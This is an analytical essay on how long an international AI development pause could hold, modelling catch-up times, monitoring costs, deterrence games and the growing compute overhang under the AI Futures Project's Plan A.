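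| Breach begins | Gap between the two countries' systems | Time to draw level |
|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | Unchanged | 12 months |
| Month 12 | Unchanged | 8.61 months |
| Month 24 | Unchanged | 5.74 months |

Tests of the two countries' AI systems would find the same gap on all three dates, so they can't show how much time is left. An inspection scheme designed for the first day may also stop working without anyone noticing. If inspectors reliably discover a breach within ten months, the leader has two months to spare at the start of the pause. If the follower breached the pause after a year of compliance, it would overtake the leader before the inspectors reported the breach.

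Compute grows sixteenfold over the two years, which would cut a given training run to a sixteenth of its length, but the catch-up time only halves. This is because extra compute has diminishing returns in research, and because diffusion depends on what the leader has already achieved, not on the follower's chips. A breach that consists mostly of computing will therefore speed up much more than one that depends on new research or diffusion.

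The decline hardly depends on how fast AI would advance without a pause. In the main case, AI at full speed takes 18 months to get from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. When Gan doubles this to 36 months, the catch-up time after two years of compliance rises only from 5.74 to 5.80 months.

### Why close rivals have less time

In the main case, diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's progress at the start of the breach. The follower's own research is 13% as fast as the leader's full-speed research would be at the same date and capability, a pace that a country with 1.7% of the leader's compute could manage. Gan then makes the follower more self-reliant while keeping it six months behind.

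| Follower's own research, relative to the leader's | Share of initial progress from diffusion | Catch-up time at month 0 | Month 12 | Month 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 81% | 12.0 months | 8.61 | 5.74 |
| 27% | 61% | 9.1 months | 5.91 | 3.55 |
| 42% | 41% | 7.6 months | 4.61 | 2.60 |
| 71% | None | 6.0 months | 3.26 | 1.71 |
| 100% | None | 4.4 months | 2.37 | 1.22 |

All but the last of these followers advance equally fast at the start of the breach. They catch up at different times because progress from a follower's own research does not fade as the gap closes, and because new chips speed up that research. The follower in the last row has as much compute as the leader and learns nothing from it, yet closes a six-month lag in 4.4 months. Catch-up time also shrinks faster for followers that rely more on their own research. After two years of compliance, it falls to 28% of its original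 length for the follower in the fourth row, compared with 48% for the one in the first row.

If the two countries' AI systems are equally capable, there is no gap to close. A party that cheats is ahead at once, so the time to draw level is zero. Gan therefore measures the window by the size of the lead that a defector would need for the breach to be decisive. That lead, Δ, is the distance that a country advancing at full speed would cover in the first Δ months after the start of the pause. For a breach after *d* months of compliance, the time needed to cover the same distance is

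τ = (1/γ) × ln[1 + (e^(γΔ) − 1) × e^(−γd)]

where γ is the growth rate of research capacity. The expression e^(γΔ) − 1 represents the research needed to get the decisive lead. It is multiplied by e^(−γd) because a country that has been accumulating chips for longer does more of that research each month. If a decisive lead is one that takes twelve months to build at the start of the pause, it takes 7.02 months after one year of compliance and 3.86 after two.

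This measure also applies to a leader that cheats. Gan's main case assumes that the leader's window stays at twelve months. But if a breach by the leader also becomes decisive after twelve months' worth of progress, its window shrinks in the same way. The leader's window is then shorter than the follower's at every date after the start, so the follower would have more reason than the leader to worry about a breach by the other side.

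The hardest of these inputs to estimate is how large a lead would be decisive. After two years, the window is down to 1.71 months if a six-month lead is decisive, but still 6.52 months if it takes an eighteen-month lead. We can't use the model to choose between these leads, because the answer depends on what a country could do with better AI before the other country caught up.

### Are the inputs realistic?

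Two of Gan's illustrative inputs, the six-month lag and the twelve-month catch-up, come from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which puts the lead at four to eight months. The 81% share for diffusion is the value that makes those two judgments consistent. If catching up still took twelve months, the constant-speed version would imply a share of 94% for a four-month lead and 58% for an eight-month lead.

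The model also assumes that compute doubles every six months, which is close to the recent worldwide rate, but a cap might slow that growth. In the example of the two states, chip stocks grow only tenfold in ten years. At that rate, the constant-speed formula gives a catch-up time of 10.6 months after two years of compliance and about six months after ten years. If chip stocks did not grow at all, catch-up time in this model would not shrink.

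On the other hand, the model assumes that compliance stops all capability research during the pause, and that no new algorithms come from illicit research or lawful work on small systems. That is optimistic, given how much progress small experiments can produce. If better algorithms increased effective research compute in the same way as extra chips, even a 1.6x gain per year would cut the constant-speed catch-up time after two years from 5.1 months to 3.6, and a 5x gain per year would cut it to 1.3. This adjustment is rough, since nobody knows whether a method that reduces the compute needed for training does the same for experiments to the same degree.

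Diffusion is easier to check against evidence, because Chinese developers have been following American ones for years. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen, measured between public releases. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, argued in December 2026 that the real lead was probably about two months longer, since American companies often use their best models internally before releasing them.

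For Gan's model, it matters more how far behind China would be if it could not learn from American laboratories. ChinaTalk estimates 13 to 14 months, compared with 6 to 7 today. It relies mainly on the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, which reasons that the leading American laboratories' advantage in compute, about 16x, should by itself put them 13 months ahead. The institute estimates that distillation reduces China's lag by about 6.5 months.

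According to ChinaTalk, the full benefit of following is probably somewhat larger, because Chinese laboratories can also buy training data more cheaply once it is a few months old, use techniques that others have already shown to work, and perhaps steal secrets.

So following the leader seems to have roughly halved China's lag. Gan's 81% is a share of the follower's speed rather than a reduction in lag, but there are two rough ways to compare them. The first uses the 16x difference in compute. In Gan's model, research speed grows with the square root of compute, so China's own research would be about 25% as fast as the leader's, which is near the second row of the table on close rivals.

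The second reading uses the estimated lag. To stay 13 to 14 months behind without help, a follower would need to do research about as fast as the leader did 13 to 14 months earlier. With research capacity doubling every year, that is about 46% of the leader's current speed, near the third row. On either reading, diffusion supplies about 40% to 60% of the follower's progress rather than 81%. Catching up would take roughly 7.6 to 9.1 months at the start of the pause, not 12, and 2.6 to 3.6 months after two years of compliance.

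This comparison depends on uncertain estimates. The distillation estimate relies on scarce evidence, including DeepSeek's own experiments, and other estimates of China's dependence vary widely. Diffusion could also change during a pause. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new defences have cut the data that distillers harvest by 90% to 99%, though it expects distillers to find ways around them. In Gan's model, halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the initial catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9.

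Defences against distillation would not stop researchers from changing jobs, talking to one another or rebuilding an idea from public information. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts protein shapes. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months. Epoch AI also suggests that just knowing something is possible may prompt others to work on it.

### What does the follower gain by drawing level?

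Gan's catch-up times all measure how long the follower takes to match the leader's frozen systems, but matching them may not give the follower a decisive advantage. In the main case, a follower that cheats on the first day overtakes the leader in month 12. Even if the leader notices nothing and waits for the pause to end as planned in month 36, the leader is still first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6.

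The follower loses despite a three-year head start because, once it is in front, it has nobody to copy. Its own research is slow, while the leader restarts with all the chips it has accumulated. This follower never breaks out if breakout means finishing first, but catching up with the leader may be enough if breakout means gaining a capability it can use before the leader recovers, such as a way to disable the leader's data centres.

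However, the leader's reassuring win in the main case depends on the follower's weak research, and a fairly modest change in that assumption reverses it. Suppose the follower does research 27% as fast as the leader, roughly what the 16x difference in compute implies. Under Gan's equations, it would then finish around month 37, slightly before the leader. At 42%, it would finish around month 31, before the leader had restarted. A follower with as much compute as the leader would finish around month 20.

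These dates all assume that the leader doesn't notice the breach. If it discovered the breach and restarted in month 24, its accumulated chips would let it finish in about six and a half months, compared with eighteen at the start of the pause. It would finish in the middle of month 31, well ahead of the follower at 27% and about level with the one at 42%.

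## When does a shorter breakout time make cheating pay?

A country that could break out quickly might still comply because it expects to be caught in time or has little to gain. Gan combines these considerations in a game between a leading country and a follower, covering one review of an agreement to pause. The leader proposes a level of monitoring, and the follower accepts or refuses. If it refuses, both countries race. If it accepts, both pay for the monitoring, and then each decides whether to pause its AI programme or secretly continue it.

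### The four outcomes

Each country's payoff depends on what both of them do. The numbers below are the payoffs before either country pays for monitoring.

| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| Country pauses | 2.5 (cooperation) | 0.6 (waiting while the rival advances) |
| Country advances | 3.2 (unanswered breakout) | 1.0 (race) |

Gan calculates these numbers from simpler assumptions. A country values its survival at 1 and full strategic control at 4, and expects half of that control unless one side breaks out. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both countries pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. Cooperation yields 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5, and an unanswered breakout yields 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2. Gan admits that no evidence guides the values of survival and control, so the example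 can show what the result depends on but can't forecast how long a real treaty would last.

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing whatever the other does, since it gets 3.2 instead of 2.5 if the other holds back and 1.0 instead of 0.6 if the other advances. Both therefore advance and get 1.0, although both would prefer the 2.5 they would get if both held back, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. An agreement that holds gains each country 1.5, and that gain has to cover the cost of monitoring.

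### How much monitoring deters a breach?

Let *m* be the average number of findings per month that monitoring would produce against a country that is cheating. If the other side has a response window of *w* months, the chance of at least one finding in time is

1 − e^(−mw)

After a timely finding, the other country restarts its programme and the cheater gets the race payoff of 1.0. Without one, the cheater gets 3.2. Cheating doesn't pay as long as

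3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5

Solving for *m* gives the least monitoring that deters:

m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln[(3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)] = 0.383

The quantity ξ measures how tempting a breakout is. It compares a country's gain from cheating successfully (2.2) with its gain from cooperating (1.5), both measured relative to a race.

With these payoffs, a 32% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. The required chance is the same for any window length, but reaching it in a shorter window takes more intense monitoring. A twelve-month window requires about 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months on average. A six-month window requires twice that rate.

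A nervous government might not accept a 32% chance of detection, because a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. The monitoring deters cheating only if the other side shares Gan's view of the payoffs. Reducing a breach's success rate to 10% would take six times as much monitoring and cost each party about 5.2, far more than the 1.5 that the agreement is worth to it.

### The critical window

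Monitoring costs each country 27 times *m*. Neither will pay more than its gain of 1.5, so *m* can be at most 1.5/27, or 0.0556 findings a month. An agreement can hold only if the monitoring that deters is no more than the monitoring both sides will pay for:

0.383/w ≤ 0.0556, which means w ≥ 6.89 months

Gan calls 6.89 months the critical window. If the follower can catch up in less time, the parties lack the means to deter it.

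In the main case, the leader can restart immediately after a finding of cheating, so its response window equals the time the follower needs to catch up. That time shrinks as chips accumulate.

| Month of the pause | Response window | Findings per month needed | Cost to each country (limit 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.032 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 0.037 | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 0.045 | 1.20 |
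| 18 | 7.10 months | 0.054 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.067 | 1.80 |

The window reaches 6.89 months at month 18.9, and after that each country loses more by keeping the agreement than it would in a race. Inspectors could still deter a breach in month 24, but each country would have to give up 1.80 to avoid a race in which it would lose only 1.5.

On the first day, the most the parties will spend gives them a 49% chance of catching a breach in time, well above the 32% needed to deter one. By month 24, the same spending gives them only a 27% chance.

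The table shows when cooperation is possible, but it may not happen. Even in the first month, both countries will cheat if each expects the other to, so racing under a signed agreement is also an equilibrium of the game. However, the general result does not depend on the particular payoffs. Gan proves that catch-up time tends to zero as compute grows, so if the payoffs and the price of monitoring stay fixed, cooperation must become impossible at some point in a long enough pause.

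### What moves the date?

Most of the changes that Gan tries move the date by many months.

| Change to the main example | Catch-up time needed | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 months | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.45 months | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.79 months | Never possible |
| Restarting takes one month | 7.89 months | 14.8 |
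| Restarting takes two months | 8.89 months | 10.9 |
| Verified matched safety research | 5.44 months | 25.5 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 6.89 months | 10.9 |

The date for half-price monitoring comes from the 36-month length of the pause. After month 31.8, the leader would restart on schedule before a cheating follower could catch up, so the game no longer applies. With monitoring at twice the price, the follower would need to take at least 13.79 months to catch up, but it takes only 12 even on the first day of the pause.

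A delay in responding to cheating shortens cooperation by more than the delay itself. If the leader takes two months to restart, the follower's catch-up time must be two months longer for the agreement to hold. Catch-up time falls by about a month for every four months of compliance, so the delay ends cooperation about eight months sooner. Governments would therefore gain a lot by preparing their response in advance.

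Under matched safety research, the agreement commits the follower to do as much safety research as the leader, and inspectors check that it does. In Gan's simulation of a 36-month pause, this cuts the chance of catastrophe by about a third, from 2.3% to 1.6%. Applying the same proportion to the 10% in the game raises the cooperation payoff to 2.6. This makes a breakout less tempting by comparison, and both countries become willing to spend more on monitoring. The date therefore moves later as long as the extra inspections raise the cost of monitoring by less than 27%.

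Some of the main example's other assumptions favor cooperation. If the window for a breach by the leader also shrinks, instead of staying at twelve months, cooperation can end at month 12.4. The example also assumes that the two countries would share control equally after a race. If the leader expects 55% of the control, the date moves to month 10.8, because the follower then gains less from cooperating and more from a breakout.

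Assumptions about the follower matter even more. Diffusion probably supplies 40% to 60% of a follower's progress (see the previous section), below the 81% used in the main example. In Gan's game, lowering the share to 61% brings the date forward to month 8.0, and lowering it to 41% brings it forward to month 2.5.

Slower growth in chips would have the opposite effect. If chip stocks grew only tenfold in ten years, as in the example of the two states, catch-up time under the constant-speed formula would reach 6.89 months after about eight years. If algorithms also improved tenfold over that decade, and the improvement counted fully as extra research compute, this would take about four years. The AI Futures Project's Plan A includes a five-year pause, so whether catch-up time would reach 6.89 months during the pause depends largely on how fast chips and algorithms improve.

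### What if the prize grows?

All of these dates depend on the payoffs staying fixed while chips accumulate. Holding the payoffs fixed isolates the effect of time, but a breakout may be worth more to a country with more chips. Gan doesn't work out this case, though it takes only a small calculation with the same formula.

Suppose the cooperation and race payoffs stay at 2.5 and 1.0, but the payoff from an unanswered breakout rises from 3.2 to 3.5. The temptation ξ becomes ln(2.5/1.5), or 0.51, and the critical window rises from 6.89 months to about 9.2. Catch-up time falls to that level around month 10, so raising the breakout payoff by less than a tenth nearly halves the agreement's life. At a breakout payoff of about 3.9, the critical window would be the full twelve months and the agreement could barely start.

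The agreement could hold even as the payoff from breakout grew if cooperation also became more valuable, perhaps because the permitted AI systems improved. By the same formula, an increase of about 0.14 in the cooperation payoff would offset an increase of 0.3 in the breakout payoff. Whether accumulated chips make cheating more attractive therefore also depends on how they change the value of complying.

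*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* contains a simpler test that is just as sensitive to the prize. It sets the value of continued cooperation at 1, and both losing the race and catastrophe at 0. Cheating pays if

U × (1 − D) × W > 1

where U is the value of winning the race, D is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and W is the chance that the first country to defect wins. The paper suggests that U is at most 1.5 and D at least 10%. With those values, a country would need a 74% chance of winning before it cheated. If U were 2, it would need only 56%. A shorter breakout time matters here because it raises W. Fast detection keeps W close to 50%.

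In both models, a breakout succeeds as soon as the cheater gets far enough ahead. The follower in Gan's main case still finishes second, so the payoff of 3.2 makes sense for it only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself.

### When racing is too dangerous to threaten

In Gan's game, the threat to resume racing is the only punishment for a breach. The threat works only if the victim would carry it out, so the victim must get a higher payoff from racing than from waiting. With the original payoffs, the victim gets 1.0 from racing and 0.6 from waiting.

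A more dangerous race at first makes the agreement stronger. Suppose the chance of catastrophe in a race is 50% instead of 40%. The race payoff falls to 0.7, so both countries will pay more for monitoring and a cheater has more to lose from discovery. The critical window shrinks to 4.9 months and cooperation can last until about month 28. But once the danger exceeds 53%, racing pays less than waiting. The victim would then rather put up with the breach, and the follower knows it. More monitoring can't help, because the leader wouldn't act on what inspectors found. (These figures, too, are applications of Gan's formulas to cases the paper doesn't include.)

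The risk in the AI scenario behind Gan's model is well above that level. If both countries race from the start, the chance of catastrophe is 80%, twice what the game assumes. At that risk, the leader's threat is already not credible on the day the agreement is signed, so the agreement can't deter a breach.

The threat becomes credible later because safety research continues during the pause. In the model, a year of safety research at the normal pace reduces the hazard of any later system to about 36% of what it would have been. After 6.1 months, the risk has fallen enough that the leader would rather race than wait. At these risk levels, cooperation is therefore possible for only about four months, from then until month 10.4, when monitoring becomes too expensive.

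Gan also tries a case in which AI is much less dangerous, with a race carrying a 28% chance of catastrophe. The threat to restart is credible from the first day, but a pause is worth less, so cooperation is possible only until month 0.1 at the normal price of monitoring. Halving that price extends cooperation to month 5.3.

The opening date is more fragile than the closing date, because it assumes the victim can only race or do nothing. Sanctions, for example, might punish a cheater without the dangers of a race. The opening date also depends on how bad it is to lose. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, losing the race is no better than catastrophe, and racing has no separate downside, so a victim with any chance of winning would always race. A government that feared domination as much as extinction might reason the same way, and its threat to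 race would be believable from the first day.

### Shifting power and broken promises

Political scientists call a situation like this a commitment problem. Both sides prefer an agreement to a conflict, but at least one of them can't credibly promise to keep it. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, studies two states that divide a stream of benefits. Each could instead fight for a larger share, but fighting would destroy some of the benefits.

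Suppose that one state is weak now but will soon be much stronger. It would like to buy peace by promising its rival generous terms in future, but once it is strong it will have no reason to keep the promise. The rival sees this coming and attacks while it still has the advantage. Powell shows that bargaining must fail when

δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

M₁ and M₂ are what the two states could secure by fighting, B is the total value they could share in peace, and δ is the weight they put on the next period compared with this one. The left side is the shift in power in a single period, and the right side is what the states save by not fighting.

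This would apply if one country's chips grew much faster than the other's, because the slower country would have a reason to break the cap before it fell too far behind. It doesn't apply directly to a cap under which both countries' chips grow at the same rate, since neither gains power relative to the other.

Powell's analysis of first strikes comes closer to the case of equal growth. A state that chooses to keep talking gives its rival the chance to attack first, which amounts to a shift in power towards the rival. If attacking first instead of second raises a state's chance of winning by *s*, and war destroys a fraction *d* of what is at stake, patient states can't keep the peace when

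s × (1 − d) > d

If a war would destroy a fifth of the value, for instance, a first-strike advantage of 25 percentage points is enough to cause one. Under a cap, a country that complies for another month leaves its rival free to break out first. A shorter breakout time makes going first more valuable, so *s* grows as chips accumulate and algorithms improve. This mechanism supports Gan's conclusion without relying on the price of monitoring.

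The same inequality implies that if war would destroy half of what is at stake, no first-strike advantage is large enough to cause war, even if whoever strikes first is certain to win. Whether breakout time matters therefore depends on how destructive the parties expect the conflict to be. Small or gradual shifts in power also need not lead to war, because the states can adjust their bargain as they go, but a cap with fixed terms doesn't allow those adjustments.

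Powell describes a separate route to war that is more like Gan's rising cost of monitoring. A state may prefer to fight if deterring its rival indefinitely would cost more than trying to remove the threat.

Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, object that theories of shifting power don't explain how fighting solves the commitment problem. The objection is relevant to AI because breaking a cap may not solve the problem either. A country that draws ahead for six months and is then overtaken has spent resources on a race and is still in it. Short breakout times are dangerous mainly if a country can turn a brief lead into a lasting one.

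### Is deterrence bound to wear out?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that countries should cooperate, perhaps backed by deterrence, rather than race to build AI that matches the best human experts in every field. Gan credits them with observing that advances in technology can make deterrence temporary, and presents the shrinking response window as a way to measure how long deterrence lasts.

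But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mainly argue that racing is less attractive than its advocates believe. They say the advocates see a prisoner's dilemma with the same ranking of outcomes as Gan's table. They reply that a race would bring several separate risks of catastrophe, including loss of control over AI and a preventive war, and that even the winner might not be able to dominate the loser.

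If governments came to agree that advancing alone was dangerous enough, the temptation to cheat could disappear. In Gan's game, a country that advances alone faces a 20% chance of catastrophe. If that chance were 34% and the other inputs stayed the same, an unanswered breakout would leave a country no better off than cooperating. Neither side would then gain by cheating, even if it were sure of getting away with it, so breakout time would no longer matter. But deterrence depends on the risk that governments perceive, and a government that thought its own engineers were unusually careful might not be deterred.

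Coe and Vaynman (2019) challenge Gan's result more strongly in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, which models a state that might arm and another that might monitor it. As in Gan's model, the faster a state can arm, and the more its new weapons would change the balance of power, the more closely the other side must watch it. But they regard the cost of inspectors and equipment as negligible compared with that of an arms race. They prove that if monitoring also reveals nothing of military value, an agreement is always possible, however fast the breakout.

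They reason that with perfect monitoring, the other side would see a breach at once and respond as it would have without an agreement. Signing would therefore leave that side no worse off if the deal failed, and would save both sides the cost of arming if it held. In Gan's terms, if monitoring is cheap enough, the parties can make the critical window as short as they like.

This reasoning is less reassuring for an AI pause. A leader that has paused for two years has given up the better systems it would have developed without an agreement. If a cheater then breaks out faster than the leader can restart, the leader is worse off than if it had never signed. Coe and Vaynman say that similar results hold when both sides can arm, but they assume that a state can arm only modestly before the other can react. That assumption becomes less realistic as breakout time shrinks.

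Coe and Vaynman also doubt that monitoring is usually harmless. Inspectors who check for forbidden weapons may learn other secrets, and a state may refuse inspections that would make it easier to attack. They argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections in the 1990s because it feared that the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, by contrast, the great powers managed to limit large warships, which they could count through ordinary spying.

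Gan leaves this security risk out of the game. Including it would add a second limit on monitoring, set by the need for secrecy rather than by money. As breakout time shrinks, the inspections needed to deter a breach could reach that limit even if they cost almost nothing.

AI is probably closer to the difficult end of this range. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be more intrusive when a forbidden activity looks like a lawful one, and riskier when the activity shares a site with other secrets. A forbidden training run can use the same chips as a lawful one, in a data centre that may also hold military work and a company's most valuable software. Technology that let inspectors verify a run without seeing anything else would raise the ceiling on monitoring, so it could prolong an agreement even if it didn't make inspections cheaper.

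## How does the prize for cheating grow as the overhang grows?

In Gan's game, raising the payoff from a breakout by less than a tenth nearly halved the life of the agreement. Accumulated chips and methods would raise that payoff by an amount that depends on what the agreement lets accumulate. The most detailed proposal for letting compute grow under a limit is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project released in July 2026. In the scenario, which the AI Futures Project calls a recommendation rather than a prediction, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

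### What grows under Plan A

The two governments first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and track down existing ones. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, written by a contributor to the plan, reports an estimate that they could find 98.5% of existing chips. The chips go into data centres that each side can audit. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the whole world stops new training runs while the governments negotiate, then resumes under a regime called Total Research Transparency, in which leading companies must publish their algorithms.

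Scaling resumes in January 2030. Companies then train stronger systems under a capability ceiling that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s the countries stop raising it, at about the level of the most brilliant humans, and use the permitted systems to research how to make superintelligence safe. If that succeeds, around 2040 they give AI systems the final say over a few critical powers, such as nuclear weapons, and let progress continue.

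Chips keep accumulating under the plan. In a supplement to the plan, quoted by Forethought, the world's compute grows about fivefold a year (0.7 orders of magnitude) from 2030 to 2033. From 2034 to 2040, when a cap-and-trade system limits new construction, it grows by a factor of 1.3 to 2 a year (0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude).

The authors want this growth mainly because a hidden project can read about a new algorithm but can't easily get more chips. If lawful systems improve mainly through compute, the hidden project falls further behind every year. The authors estimate that a Chinese effort to divert chips, begun a year before the deal, could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute. They add that 100,000 hidden chips would give a country little advantage if lawful chips were plentiful, but might give it a real advantage if everyone else had dismantled theirs.

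Using more compute may also be the safer way to reach a given capability. Forethought criticizes the plan but accepts that very large models can reason in text that people can read, whereas smaller models might need to reason in strings of numbers (often called neuralese) to do as well. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the group behind the plan, told Semafor. The group wants to share the benefits of AI while the deal lasts, since it thinks a deal that achieved nothing for decades would probably collapse.

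### How much faster would a breakout be?

Forethought compares the growing chip stock to dry tinder piling up inside a city that has just stopped a fire at its gates. The fire represents an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve themselves faster and faster. The deal holds this back by limiting new methods, but every new data centre would make the explosion faster if the deal broke down.

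Three years of growth at 0.7 orders of magnitude make about 2, or a 100x increase in compute by the start of 2033. A fourth year at that rate and six years at 0.2 add about 2 more, so compute grows by a further 100x by 2040. Forethought combines this with the AI Futures Project's estimate that each 10x increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about 5x faster:

speed-up = 5ⁿ, where n is the number of tenfold increases in compute

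Two tenfold increases make the explosion 25 times faster in 2033, and four make it 625 times faster in 2040. Forethought rounds the latter to 600. An explosion that would take a year in 2030 would take two weeks in 2033 and about 14 hours in 2040.

By 2040 the 5x has been multiplied by itself four times, so a small error in it matters a lot. AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* gives a best guess of 6x, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 3.5x and 8x. Gan's assumption that research speed grows with the square root of compute implies 3.2x.

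| Speed-up for each 10x of compute | Speed-up in 2033 | Speed-up in 2040 | Length in 2040 of a one-year explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2x (Gan) | 10x | 100x | 3.7 days |
| 3.5x (AI Futures Project, low end) | 12x | 150x | 2.4 days |
| 5x (Forethought) | 25x | 625x | 14 hours |
| 6x (AI Futures Project, best guess) | 36x | 1,300x | 7 hours |
| 8x (AI Futures Project, high end) | 64x | 4,100x | 2 hours |

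In all these rows the explosion takes days or hours, so the conclusion seems to hold even if the 5x is well off. But the AI Futures Project estimated how much an explosion would slow down if researchers lost nine tenths of their compute. Forethought applies that estimate to an increase in compute of four orders of magnitude, and returns to compute could diminish well before then.

The growth in compute is also uncertain. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that growth in AI compute will slow from about 2.2x a year now to 1.25x by 2031, because of bottlenecks in making chips. If compute then grew 1.25x a year throughout the 2030s, it would increase less than tenfold, and an explosion in 2040 would be only about 5x faster than one in 2030. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each further 10x in scale adds about a year to the time between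 starting a project and using it. Plan A assumes that near-human AI and robots will be building the factories, which could overcome such delays. Without that, fivefold growth each year looks like a very high estimate.

Much of the 625x speedup also comes before the final pause begins. By the start of 2035, compute has grown about 1,000x, enough to make an explosion 125 times faster. Five more years of growth at 0.2 orders of magnitude per year make it another 5x faster, cutting it from about three days to 14 hours. The 5x is the better measure of how much more tempting a breach becomes while the ceiling stays fixed. Before 2035, some of the new compute goes into raising the ceiling, so permitted systems become stronger too.

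### Methods that everyone knows and nobody may use

The second stock is the published methods that Plan A's consortium forbids. Its size depends on how well the ban works. Having to publish should itself discourage research, since a company can't profit much from a discovery it has to give away. But a commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement reports that Plan A co-author Romeo Dean conceded on a podcast that most of the slowdown in algorithms has to come from regulation. Another commenter imagines an Indian company publishing a vague paper about training data. By the time American officials suspect that the method makes models smarter, several rivals are using it, and nobody thinks it is worth a diplomatic crisis. This commenter doubts that regulators could slow algorithmic progress by more than 2x. If that is right, fewer forbidden methods will pile up, but only because companies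 are already using them to get past the ceiling.

Suppose instead that the ban works perfectly while research on small systems makes methods 1.6x more efficient each year, the slowest of the estimates for fixed-size training runs. After ten years, the forbidden methods would be about 110x more efficient. If that gain had the same effect as extra compute, it would make an explosion about 25 times faster, on top of the effect of the chips. This is close to a worst case, since the consortium would presumably allow many of the gains.

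Forethought's claim that a defector could adopt these methods almost instantaneously is probably too strong. The defector would have to train a new system with the forbidden methods, and nobody would have tested them together in a large run. Some would fail, and others would interfere with one another. But a country with thousands of times today's compute could test many combinations at once, so the chip stock makes the methods easier to exploit.

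These methods also weaken Plan A's case against hidden projects. A hidden project can't use the lawful chip stock, but its researchers can read the same papers as everyone else. One reader of the follow-up post asked what would stop such a project from using the algorithms that everyone else had given up. A reply in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* is that big breakthroughs that work with little compute have been rare. That is somewhat reassuring, but smaller gains could still add up over a decade.

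The consortium would also have to agree on which methods to forbid. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan contains no decision procedures. If China used a method that it believed was allowed but the United States considered forbidden, the Americans might see this as a breakout.

### Why fear becomes a motive

As chips and methods spread, more countries and companies could attempt a breakout. If the world's compute grows 10,000x between 2030 and 2040, an owner of 0.01% of it in 2040 will have as much as the entire world had in 2030. In figures that Forethought takes from the plan, the United States' share of the world's compute falls from 80% before the deal to 35% by 2040, while China's rises from 8% to 20%. The other 45% is elsewhere. Under the 5x rule, the American advantage in research speed would fall from 5x to about 1.5x.

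This makes the follower much more like the close rivals in Gan's model, which have the shortest catch-up times. It also increases the number of parties that everyone has to trust. If each party independently has a 1% chance of cheating in a given year, the chance that at least one cheats is 2% with two parties and 18% with twenty.

A party with no wish to dominate anyone may still cheat out of fear of the others. Forethought points out that a party that expects someone else to break out will be tempted to do it first to avoid being crushed.

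We can use the payoffs from Gan's game to see how much suspicion an agreement can bear. Let *q* be the chance a country gives to its rival already cheating, and let *d* be the chance of catching any cheater in time. The country does better by complying as long as

(1 − q) × (2.2d − 0.7) ≥ 0.4q × (1 − d)

The left side is what a country gains by complying if its rival is honest, and the right side is what it loses by complying if its rival is cheating. In Gan's game, a country that waits while its rival advances still gets a payoff of 0.6. The last column of the table shows what happens if that country is crushed and gets nothing.

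| Chance of catching a breach in time | Most suspicion a country can bear | If an undetected breach leaves it with nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 49% | 65% | 43% |
| 40% | 43% | 23% |
| 35% | 21% | 10% |

On the first day of Gan's agreement, when detection can reach 49%, a country can be fairly suspicious and still prefer to comply. A shorter breakout time reduces the chance of detection, so it takes less suspicion to make a country cheat. A more complete defeat has a similar effect. By the bottom row, the 18% chance that one of twenty parties is cheating might be enough, although each of them is 99% likely to be honest. (The formula is for two countries, so this is only a rough guide.)

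Suspicion can then reinforce itself. If China thinks the Americans are close to their limit, it has more reason to expect them to cheat, and that expectation brings China closer to its own limit.

### Everyone else gets faster too

One objection is that the other parties have the same overhang. If a defector can do a year of research in two weeks, the others can too once they restart, and speeding everyone up equally doesn't change who finishes first.

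But better chips do little to shorten the defector's head start in calendar time. The table shows how much of the explosion the defector would complete before anyone else responded, under the 5x rule and assuming steady progress.

| Time before the others respond | 2030 | 2033 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 0.3% | 7% | All of it |
| One week | 2% | 48% | All of it |
| One month | 8% | All of it | All of it |

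A month's head start would take a defector through only a small part of the explosion in 2030, but through all of it in 2033. An explosion would probably start slowly and accelerate, so the percentages exaggerate early progress, but this doesn't affect the cases in which the defector finishes. Equal overhangs therefore cancel out only if the response is much quicker than the explosion. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that the plan relies partly on a threat to destroy a defector's data centres.

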